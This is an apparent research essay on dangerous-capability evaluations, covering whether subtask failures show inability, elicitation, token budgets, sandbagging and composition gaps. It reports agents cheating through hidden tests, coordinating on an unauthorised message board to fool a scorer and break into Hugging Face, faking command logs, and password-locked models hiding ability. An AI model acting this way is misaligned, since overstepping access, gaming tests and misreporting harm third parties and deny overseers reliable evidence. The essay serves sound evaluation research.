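To see why the estimates differ, suppose a model attempts the website move 100 times. It finishes honestly in 30 runs, cheats in 40 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator had prevented the cheating without affecting the other runs, the honest success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%, because nobody knows how those 40 runs would have ended.

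Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable way to record how often the model did the work as instructed. But it is the least cautious choice for supporting a claim that the model can't do the work, because a model that cheated may still have had the skill. Discarding those runs instead left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

Counting cheating as success, however, overstates what the model can do. The two cheats that METR describes depended on hidden tests and a stored answer, which existed only because the evaluators had already worked out what a correct solution looked like. A model trying to solve a new research problem would have no such tests or answer to extract. In those examples the model got a good score, or tried to get one, without showing that it could produce the real outcome. The cheating may show some skill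 at breaking into systems, but the time horizon was not meant to measure that.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

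### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents searching for workarounds caused damage. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to break in and retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

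ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given those tasks had no legitimate way to complete them, and many began looking for ways to cheat.

Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check. METR understands that OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flag.

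The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. According to METR, the agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, for example by finding records of other ExploitGym runs, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's first account, a July statement quoted in *stable systems have stable outputs* (2026), was instead that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR's explanation fits the fact that the agents already had the flags and that many were confident their tasks were impossible.

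METR also had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR says it can't rule out misleading analysis.

In this case the agents gained dangerous access to some of Hugging Face's private database records and software repositories without, as far as METR could tell, finding a general way past the scorer. Many of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down, so METR doesn't know whether they would eventually have succeeded in cheating. An evaluator who checked only whether the agents used the specified flaws would have judged that many of them failed a hacking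 exercise, even though they were helping to break into a real company.

The incident also shows how much delegation could matter. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had assignments that originated with the same coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success so that others could learn from the results. An agent working alone can't do that because it can't continue after ending its own run.

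METR cautions that it is hard to know how difficult those milestones were, or how much of the coordination was useful. But if evaluators test one agent at a time while attackers can run hundreds together, even a reliable finding that one agent lacks a skill may not apply to the group.

### Describing steps by what they achieve

Evaluators may wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task when it could use a workaround. To avoid this, they can define each step by its function, such as getting the data onto the new server, rather than by a method, such as writing a script. They can then give the model the tools it would have in the real job and accept any method that gets the data there. A model that uses a migration tool, finds an existing copy or asks another model for help will pass.

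A model may still be able to skip a step that is defined by its function. If it uses the hosting company's automatic transfer, it doesn't need to log in to the machines, and if it updates the software early, it may not need to make repairs later. An evaluator can reduce this problem by defining steps by broader functions. A step such as "visitors can use the site on the new server" is hard to avoid, but it is nearly the whole task, which evaluators split up because they couldn't test it.

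Accepting any method also makes it easier for a model to pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. o1-preview's solution to the broken exercise counts as a success if the model only has to retrieve the flag. The evaluator still has to decide whether the same method could work against the real target.

### Overlapping tests

A capable model may fail a single test because it approached the problem in a way the test's designers didn't expect. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends several overlapping tests, so that the result doesn't depend on one hidden assumption. It also advises varying details such as the programming language and the kind of system under attack, because small differences, even in coding style or the amount of irrelevant information, can change a model's success rate. For the copying step, an evaluator could test scripting, the migration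 tool and recovery from a backup. A model that failed all three would be much less likely to have an easy way of copying the data than one that failed only the scripting test.

Overlapping tests help most when capable models fail each one for a different reason. Adding tests won't reveal a capable model if none of them allows its method, and neither will repeating the scripting test. Tests written by the same team are likely to miss some of the same methods.

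### Letting the model choose its route

In an open-ended trial, the evaluator gives the model a goal, tools and a time limit, and lets it choose how to proceed. This can reveal routes that nobody had listed. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, for example, models often reached the right answer without passing the milestones in order.

Deciding which unintended solutions to accept is difficult. CAISI points out that an agent able to write and run code can solve a task in many ways the evaluator didn't intend. Some would work in the real world, and others would only fool the scorer. An evaluator who rejects them all will miss real workarounds, and one who accepts them all will count cheating as success.

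Reviewing transcripts can help separate methods that would work outside the test from those that only exploit it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which language models check each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, plus a category for any others. The reviewing model can also separately label unintended solutions. An evaluator could then check whether the method in each labelled run would work outside the test.

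Such reviews can also miss things. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, the AI reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and sometimes made harmful actions sound more innocent than they were. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the record of a command or its result. The faked entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

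An open-ended trial shows only the ways of finishing a task that its environment allows. A single agent with no internet access can't hire another model, download a finished product or work with hundreds of copies of itself. Allowing these things would make the trial more realistic but also more dangerous, as OpenAI discovered when its agents left their test environment and used another company's servers to pursue their task.

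### Searching for a way around the failed skill

Evaluators can also test whether a skill is necessary by trying to complete the task without it. For the website move, they could ask engineers and a more capable model to move the site without writing any code. They could offer a reward for success and give them the six kinds of workaround as a checklist. If any of them succeed, scripting isn't necessary, and the tested model's failure to write a script no longer shows on its own that it can't move the site.

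Irregular sets a similar standard: test designers should have high confidence that no solution is easier than the intended one. The hacking exercise with the unexpectedly simple solution shows that this standard is hard to meet, even for people who know an exercise well.

Failing to find a workaround is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. If a capable model makes 100 independent attempts to move the website without scripting and never succeeds, the evaluator can rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3% for that model with those tools. Another model might have different strengths, new tools might make other methods possible, and attackers might search for much longer. A few people searching for a week also try far fewer methods than hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries.

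## When is a failed subtask a fault of the test rather than a missing skill?

Even when a task has no workaround, a failed test rules out the whole task only if the model lacks the skill being tested. Suppose a model fails to configure a server because a bug in the test software cut off the last lines of its instructions. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the model can configure a server.

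### Spurious and real failures

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task, such as repairing a bug or training the model slightly to stop it refusing. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea or struggling to use information from earlier in a long job, have no obvious fix. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix would help on one task but could do harm on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

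METR's "real" failures include those that better tools would fix, if the tools would take a lot of work to design. A real failure therefore isn't necessarily permanent, and it may not be a missing skill.

Failures that come from a model's habits are harder to classify than bugs. METR suggests calling them spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them, a language model could learn to spot them too, and the errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, a model that always leaves the last part of the website move for a human has a bad habit, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a job will take is probably bad at estimating.

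Under the guidelines, evaluators first improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks and then run the real test. If a spurious failure occurs in the real test, they fix it and either rerun the task or let the model continue, or they count the run as a success. They try to fix real failures on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the test count against the model. They may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real. If the aim is to show that a model can't do one dangerous task, treating tradeoffs as spurious is safer, because an attacker wouldn't care whether a fix made the model worse at everything else.

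METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses, and had not yet tested whether the categories behave as it expected.

### A check for each cause

| Cause of a false failure | In the website move | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts or tools | The model's command line cuts off long error messages | Have a person and a model known to have the skill try the subtask with the same instructions and tools |
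| Too small a budget | The run ends while the model is still copying data | Raise the limit until the results level off |
| Refusal | The model takes the login for a break-in and declines | Read the transcripts, then test a version trained not to refuse |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model recognises a test and configures the server badly on purpose | Train the model on a correct demonstration and test it again |
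| Broken grading | The grading program looks for the site at the wrong address | Put a known correct solution through the grading program |
| Missing context | The test leaves out what the model would have learned while copying the data | Start the subtask from the model's own earlier work |

Even when a person completes a subtask, the tools may still be partly why the model failed. METR notes that some online services block visitors that behave like bots, and that people may rely on information the model can't see. Testing the model with several scaffolds helps show whether the tools are at fault. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, but an evaluator who had used only the Codex scaffold might have reported a time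 horizon less than half as long as METR's.

A model may refuse a task without saying so, by doing part of it and suggesting that someone else finish, or by writing instructions for moving a website instead of moving it. METR counts both as spurious failures, along with open refusals on ethical grounds, because a small amount of extra training would probably remove them.

To look for broken tests, METR read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased, because it checked only the failures for mistakes and would have missed any undeserved successes. This bias tends to overstate the model's ability, so it is the safer kind of error when the result is used to argue that a model can't do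 something.

The context that a test leaves out can include feedback on the model's attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models answer questions more than once on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. The extra attempts raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they weren't. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on a set of command-line tasks, the feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Someone moving a website can load a page and see whether it works, so a configuration test that hides the result may be harder than the same step in the real job. But an evaluator shouldn't add feedback that the real task wouldn't provide.

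Evaluators can also look for warning signs in the scores. METR advises them to suspect poor elicitation if a model often fails easy tasks, and to investigate scores that vary wildly between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. It also recommends putting a familiar model through the whole procedure to check whether it scores about as expected.

### Runs that end too early

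*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example of a small model, Qwen3-8B, answering the same mathematics question three times. It got the right answer once, after 1,478 tokens, and a wrong answer once, after 3,032. In the other attempt, it was still calculating when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

Jiang and colleagues treat an unfinished response as *censored*, a term from medical statistics for cases where observation stops before the outcome is known. At any token budget, a model can finish correctly, finish incorrectly or not finish, and the probabilities of these three outcomes add up to one.

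Suppose 20 of 100 attempts at the website move succeed, 30 end in failure and 50 run out of tokens. The model's success rate at that token budget is 20%. If those 50 runs had continued, the rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%.

McFadyen and colleagues, from AISI and two universities, measured how much difference a larger token budget makes. They gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tests.

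| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath gain varied a lot between models, and the test used only 12 problems. The models could also submit more than one answer, and on the mathematics and exam questions they got credit if any answer was right, so some of the gain came from having more tries rather than from thinking longer.

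Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, and solved harder tasks there. A fixed budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore underestimate this year's by more. To check whether a budget is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues looked at how fast the score was still rising at the limit:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

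One study counted improvement of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling, as weak. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so failures at that limit don't show what those models could do with more tokens.

A score that has stopped rising as the token budget grows is better evidence of a limit in the model's ability, though a cap on actions or time can also stop the score from rising. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymous model regularly reached its token limits on the Cybench hacking tasks, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate, so its failures there were probably not due to the budget.

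### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test might hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and their better scores with the password showed that they had the ability. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. Another team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

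After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly and had misclassified all three honest ones. When the researchers also allowed it to train the models, it classified two correctly.

But training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the hidden ability and brought both underperforming models back to their full scores. Training them on other tasks, or to stop refusing requests, didn't work.

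The demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less for an inability claim, because if one demonstration raises the score, the original score understated what the model could do with a little help, whether or not it was sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that decide for themselves to hide an ability. Both underperforming models also came from the same base model. The tests had clear right answers, whereas for a long dangerous task, evaluators may have no correct demonstration and no safe way to make one.

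### When does elicitation give an upper bound?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what evaluators must assume before treating a model's best test result as a limit on what it will do after release. They need to consider both the people who might misuse the model and the model itself.

The number and skill of the evaluators matter relative to those of the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a test team with 100 full-time contractors. If that team can't get a model to do something dangerous, lone terrorists probably can't either, since they are likely to be fewer and less skilled. But no test team can match everyone who might work on a model whose weights are public.

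For the model, the argument is harder. Suppose evaluators train a model to move websites and then test it on sites it hasn't seen. They can treat the test result as close to its limit only if three things are true:

- If the model would underperform on the test, it also underperforms during training.
- The training penalises underperformance.
- Where training penalises underperformance, it removes it.

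The first condition may not hold if evaluators have few tasks. If they train a model on five dangerous tasks and test it on five others, the model could hold back on just one of the test tasks, and the training would never correct this.

The second may fail because people don't know the best way for a model to do the job. AI agents tested on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. In the website move, a model might do best by writing a program that tries hundreds of settings, while an engineer would study the manual and change two settings. Training the model to copy the engineer could make it worse at the job, and the evaluators would then mistake its poor imitation for the best it can do.

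Rewarding results instead of imitation avoids part of this problem, because the model can find its own methods. But it may never try the best method, either because there are too many possibilities or because it avoids that method on purpose.

The third condition can fail if evaluators have too few examples, or if the model learns a skill while working on a long task rather than during training. Redwood Research calls how well elicitation works a messy empirical question. It recommends testing an elicitation method on models deliberately trained to underperform, as Taylor and colleagues did. Such a test can show that the method recovers an ability researchers already know about, but not that it would find one nobody has seen.

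### What zero successes rule out

Even a perfect test leaves some uncertainty, because a capable model can fail by chance. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, U, is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is about 3 ÷ n. The last column shows what could happen in another 100 attempts if the true rate equaled the bound.

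| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

After 100 failures and no successes, an evaluator can't rule out with 95% confidence a success rate high enough that the next 100 attempts would probably include a success. It would take about 5,800 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that another 100 attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing one.

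These numbers assume that attempts are independent. If the test machine has no network connection, the evaluator learns no more from 100 failures on it than from one. Or suppose the evaluator runs ten attempts on each of ten websites, and all ten attempts on a site have the same result. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, so the upper bound on the share of sites the model can move is 26%, not 3%.

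Dependence also affects what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a model succeeds in 3% of attempts on average. If it has a 3% chance on every attempt at any website, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one site has about a 95% chance of success. But if it always succeeds on 3% of sites and never on the rest, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen site still have only a 3% chance of success. If the model can learn from its earlier failures, its chance of success can rise with each attempt, and a formula that assumes a constant chance may underestimate the risk.

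### Single runs and repeated sampling

*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, showed that a single run can miss many problems that models are able to solve. No model had solved more than 29% of the problems in one run, but 57% had been solved at least once across all models and runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% on average in one run, and 46% at least once in 32 runs.

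The gains shrank as the number of runs grew. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI also had GPT-5 make 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that even with many more runs, the models of the time would solve less than 70% of the set.

Those ten sets of failures still didn't prove that the problems were beyond GPT-5. In Epoch AI's example, a model gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time. Its chance of a full solution is 1 in 1,024, so it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. Tools also mattered, as ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model had.

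These figures are out of date. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, whereas the 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10%. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, a harder set of problems than those in the 2025 comparison.

Researchers have also tried to predict success over many attempts from a smaller number. In Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, the starting point is the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts at a problem:

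P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Since the success rate p differs between problems, the method estimates how these rates are spread across the set and makes more attempts at the hardest problems. Kazdan and colleagues tested it on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, using data with 10,000 attempts per problem. Its predictions were closer to the real results than those of earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

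If a model fails every attempt at every problem, the method provides no reassurance, because the best-fitting success rate is zero and the evaluator still has only the upper bound. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't check rates below about one in 10,000, and they exclude attempts in which a model learns from earlier ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. They then tracked how the highest probabilities grew as they tested more queries, which let them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method could help evaluators estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer, but a long task such as the website move has no single answer whose probability they could estimate in this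 way.

### How long a failure stays informative

A failed test describes one version of a model with particular tools and a particular budget. If any of these changes, the model may pass a test it failed before. A model that ran out of tokens might succeed with a larger budget, and one that failed to copy data might succeed with a new migration tool. A new version of the model, called a checkpoint, might pass any of the tests that an earlier one failed. For example, a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the AISI cyber range on which an earlier one had failed.

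One response is to add a safety margin by setting the limit for acceptable test results well below the dangerous level. METR (2024) argued that the margin should cover improvements the developer makes before the next evaluation, as well as those that outsiders could make if they stole the model. To estimate its size, METR measured how much agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 could improve with modest extra effort.

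METR set a margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by extrapolating from the pace of past progress, taking into account the uncertainty in its measurement and allowing for OpenAI having used similar models internally before release. From a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, it projected a worst case of about 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too low for the kinds of catastrophe it was assessing. But the projection assumed no sudden breakthrough, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it had not checked, that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities and that METR had received any methods known to greatly improve the model's performance.

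METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was below that worst case, but its estimate excluding runs that involved cheating was far above it. So even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the margin was large enough.

The other response is to repeat the tests. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which nothing changes, and testing again at the start of each one with the latest tools and training methods. The evaluator then needs a margin only for improvements that might come before the next test. This works if the developer keeps control of the model, because the developer can restrict access when a new result is worrying. Once the weights are public or stolen, a later test may show that the model can now do a subtask it used to fail, but the developer can't take the model back.

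## Does passing every part show that a model can do the whole task?

Suppose a new version of a model passes every subtask of the website move. It gets access to a machine, copies a database, configures a server, repairs a broken site and checks that a site works. It may still fail to move a website. This would be a *composition gap*, in which a model can do each tested part alone but fails the whole task.

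Testing each part separately removes some of the work in the whole task. An evaluator who sets a configuration task has already decided that configuration comes next. The instructions supply the database password, which in the real move the model would have created an hour earlier and would need to remember. A repair test starts with a known fault, but during a move the model has to detect for itself that the order form has stopped sending emails. If the cause is a mistake made while copying the data, the model has to go back and redo work it had treated as finished. Tests of single parts don't measure integration, the further skill of choosing the steps, carrying information between them, and noticing and recovering from errors.

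### Questions that need two facts

In 2022, Press and colleagues measured a very simple form of the problem. They asked models from the GPT-3 family questions that required two facts, and found that the models often failed even when they could state each fact separately. They called this the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models and a wider range of tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author from the title alone. They compared models by this ratio:

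gap = questions with both steps right but the combined answer wrong ÷ questions with both steps right

Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, with no improvement between the two largest sizes. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation without this training.

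One explanation for the gap is that a model answering immediately may work out the first fact too late to use it. In an experiment that supports this, described in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Biran and colleagues copied information from a later stage of a model's processing back to an earlier one, and the model correctly answered up to 66% of the questions it had failed. A model may also stop halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models knew nearly all the single facts in 20 pairs but correctly answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions.

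The size of the gap depends on the kinds of steps a task combines. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic step in each question. The model Qwen3 14B solved both steps separately for 88.9% of the questions but answered only 60.6% correctly when the steps were combined. The gap was small on two other benchmarks, one that links facts and one that links arithmetic steps. Moving a website mixes many kinds of work, so the small gaps on these uniform tasks give little reason to expect a small gap there.

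### Solving every milestone but not the problem

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested longer chains of reasoning with a method they call OracleLadder. For each of 354 mathematics problems, a "teacher" model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, used a reference solution to write a roadmap of milestones, each with its own answer. Six models then attempted every milestone alone, except the final step, whose answer would give away the answer to the whole problem. They also attempted the whole problem with three levels of help:

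1. No help
2. The roadmap
3. The roadmap and the correct answer to each milestone

The models had eight attempts at each milestone and eight attempts at the whole problem with each of three levels of help. One success in eight counted as a pass. Wang and colleagues recorded a composition gap if a model passed every tested milestone but failed all 24 attempts at the whole problem. This is stricter than the definition Press and colleagues used, because the model must fail even when given the milestone answers.

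| Model | Composition gap, share of the 354 problems | After removing suspected grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| Same model, trained on final answers | 43.8% | 32.5% |
| Same model, also trained on milestones | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.3% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.3% | 25.4% |

These percentages don't measure how common composition gaps are in mathematics generally, because Wang and colleagues chose problems on which one model had already shown a gap. Qwen3-8B-Base had failed each problem eight times but could solve the tested milestones. When they took problems from two public sets without requiring a model to pass the milestones, they found a composition gap on none of 35 problems from one set and one of 38 from the other. But the model they tested there could rarely solve all the milestones, so it had few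 chances to show a gap.

The result also depends on how the teacher divides a problem. The original roadmaps had about two tested milestones per problem, but for 39 of the problems, a second teacher wrote roadmaps with about seven. gpt-oss-20b passed every milestone on 35 of these problems with the original roadmaps but on only two with the new ones. As a result, 11 problems that the model failed either way moved from "composition gap" to "capability gap", the label for problems where a model fails a milestone and no help is enough.

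A model also didn't have to be very reliable to pass. One that solves each of two milestones one time in eight has about a 43% chance of passing both tests, but would get both right in a single attempt only one time in 64. Its unreliability on the milestones alone could easily make it fail the whole problem after passing the parts. But that can't explain why a model fails the whole problem when it already has the milestone answers.

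### What the composition gap contains

Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that one of the trained Qwen models failed with every kind of help. They attributed 50 of the failures to a missing step in the roadmap, 26 to a faulty reference answer, and only 18 to the model failing to combine the parts.

But when the same model tried those 18 again, it solved 11 at least once. The researchers later gave all the milestone answers to a similar model, Qwen3-8B, and checked its work by hand. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 turned out to have defective reference answers.

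In the one problem that remained as a clear example, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times when given the roadmap and both milestone answers. gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts with the same roadmap and answers, so the information was enough to solve it.

The lower range of 24–37% is therefore still a poor estimate of how often models fail to combine steps they can do. It excludes problems that an AI reviewer flagged for grading errors, but not those with incomplete roadmaps. The reviewer and the human auditors also often disagreed about which problems had grading errors. The study does show that models sometimes fail to combine steps they can do, but when a model passes every part and fails the whole task, an evaluator should first check whether the listed parts are enough to finish it.

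### Solving the problem after failing a milestone

The study's counts also show how often models solved a problem without help despite failing at least one of its milestones. The percentages below come from comparing the results for all 354 problems with the results for problems where a model passed every milestone.

| Model | Solved without help, every milestone passed | Solved without help, a milestone failed |
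|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70 of 306 (23%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Same model, trained on final answers | 88 of 296 (30%) | 18 of 58 (31%) |
| Same model, also trained on milestones | 88 of 314 (28%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 141 of 306 (46%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 of 268 (14%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 108 of 264 (41%) | 35 of 90 (39%) |
| All six | 533 of 1,754 (30%) | 101 of 370 (27%) |

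Failing a milestone was almost no evidence that a model would fail the whole problem. Two of the six models had a slightly higher success rate on problems where they had failed a milestone.

Some of the 101 solutions may have used the milestone that the model had failed. A model can fail eight times by chance at something it can do, and the grading program sometimes rejected correct answers. The selection also favoured easy milestones, because Qwen3-8B-Base had solved all of them at least once. This made a failure less likely to reflect a real obstacle. In other cases, the model may have found a route that didn't use the milestone. The counts can't separate these explanations, but under any of them it would be wrong to conclude from the failed milestone that the model couldn't do the whole task.

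The same thing happened on one of the public problem sets. Qwen3-8B failed at least one milestone on each of the 35 problems, yet solved 16 of them without help. An evaluator who treated every milestone as necessary would have predicted that the model would solve none.

A model may also use information that it can't state when asked. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models questions that required information from two documents, after removing any that a model could answer without both. Gemma-3-27B failed a separate question about the first document in 7% of the cases it answered correctly when everything was in English, and in up to 33% when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. Adding documents on similar topics sharply reduced its success in these cases, which suggests that it had been using the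 first document.

### Do failures reassure more than successes alarm?

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but that passing one does not prove a model is dangerous. Its example is whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. Even after a model passes a test, critics can say that the exercise was too easy, that attackers would not have a professional laboratory, or that they would struggle to get the materials.

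Developers then replace the test with a harder one. The essay warns that models could eventually match experts on every available test while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. It proposes agreeing in advance on a test that would settle the matter, such as a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, some with an AI mentor and some with only the internet.

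The composition gap supports the essay's claim about success, since a model that passes every part may still fail the whole task. But a failed test is less reassuring than the essay claims, because the model may find a way around the part it failed, or the test may be faulty.

The essay's example shows that this reassurance can be fragile. The essay says a developer could "breathe a sigh of relief" because models did much worse than researchers at correcting laboratory instructions. But according to a footnote, the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't, and web search or extra training might have greatly improved the models' scores. In the essay's hypothetical, a model passes the test a year later. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had almost matched human experts on that test.

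When an evaluator isn't sure that a skill is necessary, a pass can be as informative as a failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can move the website. Suppose also that 80% of capable models would pass all five subtasks, compared with 20% of incapable ones. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

P(capable given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

P(capable given a failure) = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

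A pass multiplies the odds that the model is capable by four, and a failure divides them by four. A developer who relied on the failure but dismissed the pass as inconclusive would treat equally strong evidence differently.

One practical reason for the different treatment is that responding to a pass can be expensive. The essay mentions protecting the model's weights, strengthening its refusals and pausing development. But releasing a dangerous model could do great harm, so a developer who demands strong evidence before taking precautions should also demand strong evidence that a model can't do the task.

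### When the model can't put the parts together

A model's failure to combine the parts can itself support a claim that it can't do the whole task. Every route with more than one step requires someone or something to put the steps together, so it is easier to argue that integration is necessary than that a particular method, such as scripting, is. If a model fails many attempts at the whole website move, even when an evaluator supplies a correct copy of the data and a working configuration file, that is good evidence that it can't organise the job under those conditions. The evaluator should also show that another model or a person can finish the move with the same materials, because otherwise the materials may lack something essential.

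But the tested model doesn't have to do the integration itself. A second model could plan the move, hand over one stage at a time and decide what to do when something breaks. An ordinary program could store passwords and file locations, test every page after each stage and send the model back to fix errors. The claim that the model can't do the whole task would then apply to the model working alone, but not to the model with this planner or program.

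A small programming study by Wang and colleagues shows how much outside planning can help. It used ten problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in four attempts. Another model divided each solution into short pieces of code, called helper functions. The researchers accepted a division only if the complete program passed its tests, which made the parts more trustworthy than many of the mathematics roadmaps.

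| Help given | Successful attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 1 of 10 |
| A plan and descriptions of the helper functions | 41.2% | 6 of 10 |
| The plan and finished helper functions | 88.8% | 10 of 10 |

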